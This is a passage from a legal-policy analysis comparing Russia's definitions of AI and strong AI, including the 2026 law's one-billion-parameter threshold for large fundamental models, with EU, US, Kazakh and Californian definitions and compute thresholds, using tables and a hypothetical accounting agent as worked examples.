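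He also wrote that the Strategy provides for "creating the conditions" for strong AI. This is an easier aim than that of the original paragraph 30, which listed the creation of strong AI itself among the results that basic research must seek. A new laboratory or a supercomputer could count as a condition even if nobody ever built strong AI. The 2030 targets that TASS reported concern sales of AI services, the number of graduates and public trust, and none of them measures progress towards strong AI.

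Russian officials soon began to treat strong AI as a nearer prospect. In December 2024, Putin told a conference in Moscow that experts expected reasoning models to lead to strong AI (transcript in President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024). Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. By late 2026, developers had built them into general-purpose agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser and a code editor.

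Suppose a small company tells such an agent to move its accounts into a new program. The agent reads both manuals, writes a script to convert the files and runs it. It notices that the script has swapped days and months, fixes the mistake, and asks the accountant about two invoices with the same number. The next day it translates a contract and plans a delivery route for the company.

The agent meets the 2019 definition, which required strong AI to solve "various" tasks. It fails Osadchuk's version, because "any" task a person can solve includes physical tasks such as repairing a tap. Limiting the definition to intellectual tasks would make it easier to meet, but a single such task that people can solve and the agent cannot would still disqualify it. "Various" is too easy to satisfy, since three or four unrelated tasks would arguably be enough.

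The message to the accountant is enough to meet the interaction requirement. Ordinary chatbots met it years ago, so it does little to distinguish strong AI from other kinds.

The agent adapted when it found the swapped dates and changed its script without help, but its parameters did not change. If the company buys another accounting program next year, the agent will start from the same training, unless it or someone else kept notes from the first job. Whether it adapts "independently" therefore depends on the period. It does within one job, but over several years its developers do most of the adapting by training new versions. Neither the 2019 wording nor Osadchuk's description specifies a period.

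The 2019 text used "think", and Osadchuk uses "understand". If either word means only that the agent handles problems sensibly, success at the accounting job is good evidence that it does. But if the word requires a mind, as Searle's strong AI did, no amount of successful accounting would show that the agent has one.

A reader would have to call this agent strong AI if they took "various" literally, counted adaptation within a job and treated thinking as behaviour. A reader who insists on "any" task could reject the label for as long as the agent still failed at something. Osadchuk contrasted strong AI with ordinary AI, which developers build for specific tasks and which cannot easily transfer knowledge to other fields. That contrast no longer separates strong AI from ordinary AI, because general-purpose agents now routinely transfer knowledge between fields.

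No one is responsible for choosing between these readings. Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, but *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* (TASS) reports that its tasks are to coordinate federal and regional authorities, the central bank and other organisations. Deciding whether a particular system is strong AI would be closer to the work of a standards body.

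In any case, the label would not create any duty for the agent's developer under the Strategy, such as a duty to test, register or restrict the agent. Deineko argued that strategic planning documents are not normative legal acts, although they are a source of information law in a broad sense. He cited two other legal scholars, Nikolai Kropachev and Vladislav Arkhipov, for the view that such documents set goals and values without directly creating rights and obligations.

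### The 2026 law and its threshold

In 2026, lawmakers turned to duties and rights and built the new law around the large fundamental model. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the presidential council on civil legislation criticized the original bill, which set out principles for regulating the uses of AI. That bill covered the entire AI market, while the adopted law concentrates on large models, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. The firm's title is fair if it means the first such law for the whole country, but an earlier federal statute, the Moscow law of 2020, had already defined AI.

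The State Duma adopted the bill on 8 July, the Federation Council approved it on 17 July, and the signed law appeared on the official portal on 26 July. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives its definition of a large fundamental model as a computer program that:

- carries out a large number of intellectual tasks at the same level as a person;
- provides information, makes decisions or forecasts results for goals that a person sets;
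- contains at least one billion parameters.

Interfax's report on the earlier vote, *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), uses the phrase "a level comparable to that of a person" in the first condition, which is closer to the Strategy's language. A model that does better than people should qualify too, since it would be strange to support a program that translates as well as a person but not one that translates better.

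A model with 0.5 billion parameters has half the required number, so it is outside the definition however well it performs. A model with 7 billion has enough parameters but must still meet the other conditions. If its developers trained it only to predict the structure of proteins, it performs one kind of task and fails the first condition. If they trained it as a general chatbot, the result depends on how many tasks count as "a large number" and which person's level it is compared with. For example, it may summarise a report as well as an office worker but reason about a contract worse than a lawyer.

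Counting parameters is easy for anyone with the model's files, and the count is harder to dispute than the file size. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, which makes the 7-billion-parameter model about 14 gigabytes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces it to 3.5 gigabytes, but it still has 7 billion parameters, so the law's threshold applies as before.

The definition applies the parameter threshold to the whole program. A program that combines two networks of 0.6 billion parameters each has 1.2 billion in total and apparently qualifies, although neither network would qualify alone. A developer could also train a small model to copy the answers of a large one, a common technique called distillation, and produce a capable model with 0.9 billion parameters. The definition would exclude that model, although a shortfall of 0.1 billion parameters is a poor guide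 to what it can do.

One billion parameters is also a low threshold. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in full in November 2019, had 1.5 billion, but its text often became incoherent within a page, and it could not do many intellectual tasks at a human level. The threshold therefore excludes only small models, and most classifications depend on the comparison with humans, which has no agreed method of measurement.

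The comparison causes less trouble in this law than it would in a product safety law. As Denuo noted, the adopted text is a framework that mainly encourages developers. If a poor model falls outside the definition, its developer probably loses access to support, which is reasonable. The problem would become serious if parliament later attached safety duties to the same definition, because the worst models would be exempt from them.

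The law is aimed first at "sovereign" and "national" models, according to *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a note for companies on the law's antitrust risks published by the Association of European Businesses. Since the law mainly offers incentives, a Russian developer can probably use either status to get preferential support.

The definition of a large fundamental model comes close to the idea of strong AI without using the term. A program that does a large number of intellectual tasks as well as a person already has the first ability in paragraph 9 of the 2019 text. The law's definition omits thinking and adaptation, the two abilities that caused the most difficulty with the accounting agent. It also requires that a person set the goals, so a system that pursued only goals it chose itself would not qualify, however intelligent it was. Ordinary agents meet this condition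 because they work towards goals that people give them. Parliament could thus regulate systems with much of the breadth once expected of strong AI without deciding whether strong AI exists.

### The proposal of November 2026

Putin proposed another update on 26 November 2026, at the same annual conference where he had spoken about reasoning models. He argued that leading in AI requires both advanced products and people and autonomous systems working together as smoothly as possible. Management, production, the economy and social services would have to change to make this possible, he said. Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes him as proposing to update the Strategy, "designed to 2036", and to approve a national action plan. This is a programme for using AI throughout the country, with an emphasis on existing autonomous systems.

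The Strategy that Putin approved in 2019 and amended in 2024 runs to 2030, as its title states. In Russian, the phrase "designed to 2036" can describe either this Strategy or the one Putin wants. *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (2026), a report in parliament's newspaper, also links 2036 to the Strategy without making clear which version it means. Neither report cites a decree that moved the end date.

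The year 2036 clearly comes from the decree on national development goals that Putin signed in May 2024, which sets goals to 2030 with a further horizon of 2036. Deineko noted that the national project on the data economy would follow the same timetable. An AI strategy that ended in 2030 would stop six years before these plans, so an extension would make administrative sense. But the May 2024 decree is separate and does not itself extend the Strategy. Both reports of the speech describe a proposal, not a signed decree, and a speech cannot amend the Strategy's definitions.

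## How the Russian definitions compare with European and American ones

The Strategy and the 2026 law both compare AI with people. The European Union's AI Act and the main civilian definition in American federal law contain no such comparison. But an American defence statute from 2018 refers to systems that "think or act like a human", so the comparison is not unique to Russia.

### Where the Western definitions come from

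Most European and American definitions of AI derive from a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in May 2019, five months before Putin signed Decree No. 490. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, quotes the recommendation as describing a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people define. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The new wording covers "explicit or implicit" objectives, adds content to the list of outputs, and requires the system to infer how to produce those outputs.

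The AI Act of 2024 follows the revised wording closely. Article 3(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, describes a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. In Article 3, it only reworded the term "safety component" and added two categories of smaller company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

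The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put almost the same definition into its AI convention of 17 May 2024, two years after expelling Russia. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, call the convention the first binding international treaty on AI. They also write that Russia chose not to follow the EU's universal AI Act, which helps explain why Russia's vocabulary stayed separate.

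American federal law has two relevant definitions. The civilian one, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). Congress took the OECD's 2019 wording, left out its sentence on autonomy, and added three steps: the system perceives an environment, abstracts its perceptions into models, and uses "model inference" to formulate options.

Section 238(g) of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 gives five descriptions of AI, and a system that fits any of them counts as AI. Congress may have seen this definition as provisional, since the same section required the defence secretary to produce one by August 2019, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted. *Modifications to Joint Artificial Intelligence Research, Development, and Transition Activities* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposed House amendment, would rewrite parts of section 238, starting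 with who coordinates the Pentagon's AI work.

### Five points of comparison

| Point | Strategy, paragraph 5(a) | EU AI Act | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Section 238(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it defines | A set of technological solutions | A machine-based system | A machine-based system | Systems or a set of techniques |
| Human comparison | Results at least comparable with human ones | None | None | Human-like abilities or design |
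| Learning and inference | Self-learning, perhaps only as an example | Inference required, learning in use optional | Inference from a model | Learning is one way to qualify |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Some required | Not mentioned | One way to qualify |
| Who has duties | Officials | Providers and users of certain systems | Federal agencies | The defence department |

The Strategy and Section 238(g) are the two texts that mention people. The Strategy compares a system's results with those of humans, while Section 238(g) refers to the kind of task ("requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning") or to what the designers intended. A diagnostic program that misses most tumours could fall outside paragraph 5(a) of the Strategy but would still count as AI under Section 238(g). One of that section's five descriptions covers techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", whether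 or not they succeed.

The EU definition contains no test of quality either, but the European Commission came close to adding one. Its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Checking a program against a simple average is much easier than checking it against human intellect. But the exclusion has a similar side effect, because the developer of an elaborate neural network that forecasts no better than the average could argue that the network is not AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

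The definitions differ less on hardware than their wording suggests. The Strategy's set of solutions includes infrastructure, and the EU guidelines count processors, memory and networking units as parts of a machine. In the EU, though, this hardware belongs to a particular system with a provider who is responsible for it. Regulators need to identify that system and its provider, while a ministry mainly needs a category for its spending. Section 238(g) in the US also served a budget, and its "set of techniques" is about as loose as the Russian phrase.

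The EU definition distinguishes AI from other software mainly by its ability to infer. In the Commission's view, a system can infer either because developers trained it on data or because it draws conclusions from knowledge they encoded. A program that only executes rules written by people does not qualify. Inference can take place during development, so a model that developers train once and then freeze still qualifies. The word "may" before "adaptiveness" confirms this, whereas the bracket in paragraph 5(a) left it unclear.

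The autonomy requirement excludes far fewer systems. The Commission requires autonomy, but a system has enough of it if it produces an output that no person has exactly specified, even when a person types in every input, so a calculator could arguably meet the requirement.

The definitions differ most in the consequences of meeting them. In the EU, a system that meets the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act may fall under a ban, the rules for high-risk systems or a duty of transparency. The definition therefore determines who can be subject to these rules, although the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The American definitions mainly serve to organise the government's own research, purchases and spending, so they function more like the Strategy's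 definitions than the AI Act's.

The American definitions share some of the Russian definition's problems. Cavello and colleagues warn that section 238(g) invites "AI washing", in which people relabel ordinary software as AI to obtain money or prestige. Their examples of the commercial practice include smart appliances, which are similar to the regional ministry's thousand kettles. They also found that definitions written for budgets caused trouble when officials reused them in regulation. Russian lawmakers reused the Strategy's wording in this way in the Moscow law of 2020.

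### The four systems again

| System | Strategy, 2019 | EU AI Act | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Section 238(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, unless the bracket is a requirement | No | Probably not | Arguably |
| 1980s expert system | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Spam filter | Depends on the measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbot | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

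The EU wording handles the calculator best. The Commission's guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheets because spreadsheets follow fixed rules, and a spreadsheet can do everything a pocket calculator does. The civilian American definition probably excludes the calculator too, since it builds no model of anything it perceives. The earlier difficulty with mental arithmetic also applies to section 238(g).

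The texts differ most on expert systems. Paragraph 6 of the Strategy treats them as a forerunner of AI, but the Commission's guidelines name early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, because they reason from knowledge that doctors supplied. The guidelines are not entirely consistent, since they also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", and the Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A program that chains several hundred rules is probably reasoning in the Commission's sense, while one that looks up a single rule is not, but the guidelines do not specify how much chaining is enough. Under 9401(3), it is unclear whether an expert system's model qualifies, because specialists and programmers built it and the statute requires analysis "in an automated manner".

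Chess programs raise the same difficulty. The guidelines list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula. Deep Blue worked in broadly this way, so the Commission has apparently left it out. Kalyaev had ridiculed the Russian draft for the same omission.

The spam filter, which was hard to classify under the Russian definitions, is clearly an AI system under the European one. The Commission uses one as its example of supervised learning, or training on data that people have labelled. The filter qualifies even though people chose the labels, it has stopped learning, and a person might sort the mail better. A filter with poor training data also qualifies, unless it performs no better than a basic statistical rule.

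The chatbot meets every definition. It fits the civilian American one least well because that definition predates the OECD's addition of "content" to its list of outputs. The omission makes little practical difference, however, because chatbots routinely give recommendations, which the American definition covers.

### Kazakhstan's human comparison

Kazakhstan's definition of AI is the closest foreign one to Russia's. Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence*, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed on 17 November 2025, defines AI as the "functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans". The results must be "comparable to or superior to" those of human intellectual activity, which matches the Strategy's 2024 wording. The Kazakh text omits "specific tasks" and the search for solutions, and it defines AI as an ability, while the Strategy defines it as a set of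 solutions.

This law has been in force since 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”* (2025). Owners must manage risks, secure their systems and keep documentation. The law bans some systems, such as those that manipulate people into harmful decisions, and classifies the rest by risk and by how far a person can correct or cancel the system's decisions. It is therefore a test of the concern that defining AI by comparison with humans in a protective law would exempt bad products.

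The drafters partly avoided the problem, perhaps by accident. Most duties concern an "artificial intelligence system", which the law defines as something that runs on AI models. A model is software for "specialized tasks" that can adapt, learn from experience and improve its own work. Neither definition mentions human results. The owner of a failing diagnostic program could still argue that it contains no AI, but the argument would be weaker than under paragraph 5(a).

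The definition of a model is also a problem because, read literally, it excludes general-purpose chatbots, whose tasks are not "specialized", and frozen spam filters, which do not learn from experience. The Kazakh government can address this under Article 13, which lets the responsible state body approve criteria for classifying a product as an AI system, roughly as Kalyaev had asked for in 2019.

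### General-purpose models and artificial general intelligence

European law has no category called strong AI. Its nearest equivalent is the general-purpose AI model, which "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition resembles the first ability in the Strategy's description of strong AI, solving various tasks, but omits thinking, interaction and adaptation. Classifying the accounting agent under European law would require no philosophical debate, because the model inside it is general-purpose and the agent is a "general-purpose AI system".

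The European definition also excludes models that developers use only for research before placing them on the market. A laboratory that built strong AI for research and did not release it would fulfil the Strategy's aim for basic research but would not be subject to the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

To identify these models, the Commission uses training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission relates this figure to models with one billion parameters, the number in Russia's 2026 law, but adds "on large datasets". That condition matters a great deal. A common estimate of training compute is

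operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. By this estimate, a model with one billion parameters must train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations.

Above 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows this threshold unchanged after the July 2026 amendments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26. Five invented models show how the numbers interact:

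| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Russia: 1 billion parameters | EU: 10^23 | EU: 10^25 | California: 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.9 billion | 20 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
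| 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show why parameter count is a poor substitute for compute. The second model is slightly smaller but was trained on a thousand times as much text, so it would almost certainly be more capable. Yet only the first passes the Russian size test, though it would probably fail the law's requirement of human-level work.

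President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set a parameter threshold. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose serious risks, such as helping non-experts design biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in the defence authorisation act for 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on the provision while it was still in a bill. The provision became law on 18 December 2025 as section 1535, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The Pentagon had to form the steering committee by 1 April 2026, and a report to Congress is due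 by 31 January 2027. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee is to make policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI and for reducing their risks.

Like the Strategy's provisions on strong AI, section 1535 assigns tasks to the state and imposes no obligations on private firms. The Strategy calls for Russian researchers to help create strong AI but sets no deadline, while section 1535 requires Pentagon officials to prepare for AGI on a timetable, whoever builds it. Section 238(g) may already have covered AGI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) read its broad wording as an apparent attempt to include both narrow AI and AGI, which the Strategy distinguishes.

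### Defining by ability and defining by compute

The argument for defining advanced AI by ability is that people's hopes and fears are about what it can do. A model that can find security holes in a power company's network causes the company the same problem whether the model is cheap or expensive. A definition by ability can also remain useful when techniques change. The Strategy's description of strong AI mentions no architecture or model size, and seven years later it can still be applied, with some argument, to agents that its drafters had never seen.

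Measurement is the main difficulty, as it was for the Strategy's comparison with humans. Examiners also need a finished model to test, which is too late if a rule is meant to make developers take precautions during training.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts because they have to plan training and allocate computing resources in advance. *Recital 112*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as a reason for the European threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. A regulator can check the estimate against hardware and running time without having to decide what counts as thinking.

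But compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. As developers improve their algorithms and distil large models into small ones, they get the same ability from fewer operations, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The threshold for later modifications also leaves a gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but much less extra training can give a model dangerous abilities.

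EU lawmakers anticipated part of this. Recital 111 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website) describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with tests of ability. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees. Otherwise they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer gains nothing by making a hopeless case. Developers must therefore come forward based on compute, but a model's abilities can determine whether the extra duties continue. This seems better than relying on either measure alone, provided the Commission has staff who can test the models. The Commission's power to enforce the rules, including by fines, began only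 on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) also reported.

The European test of ability has a standard that rises as the best models improve, a weakness the Russian test lacks. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that could help to design a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, but by then it may be far behind the newest models, and its developer may have a good argument for being released from the extra duties. Human performance is a steadier standard, but it is less useful for ranking models once most of them outperform people at the tasks in question.

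Russia's 2026 law also combines a numerical threshold with a test of ability, but a model must meet both, and the government has no evident power to include a capable model that is too small to meet the threshold. This gap matters little while the law mainly distributes support, since an excluded developer only loses some money. The European approach is better for safety duties, because overlooking a hazard can harm people who had no part in building the system.
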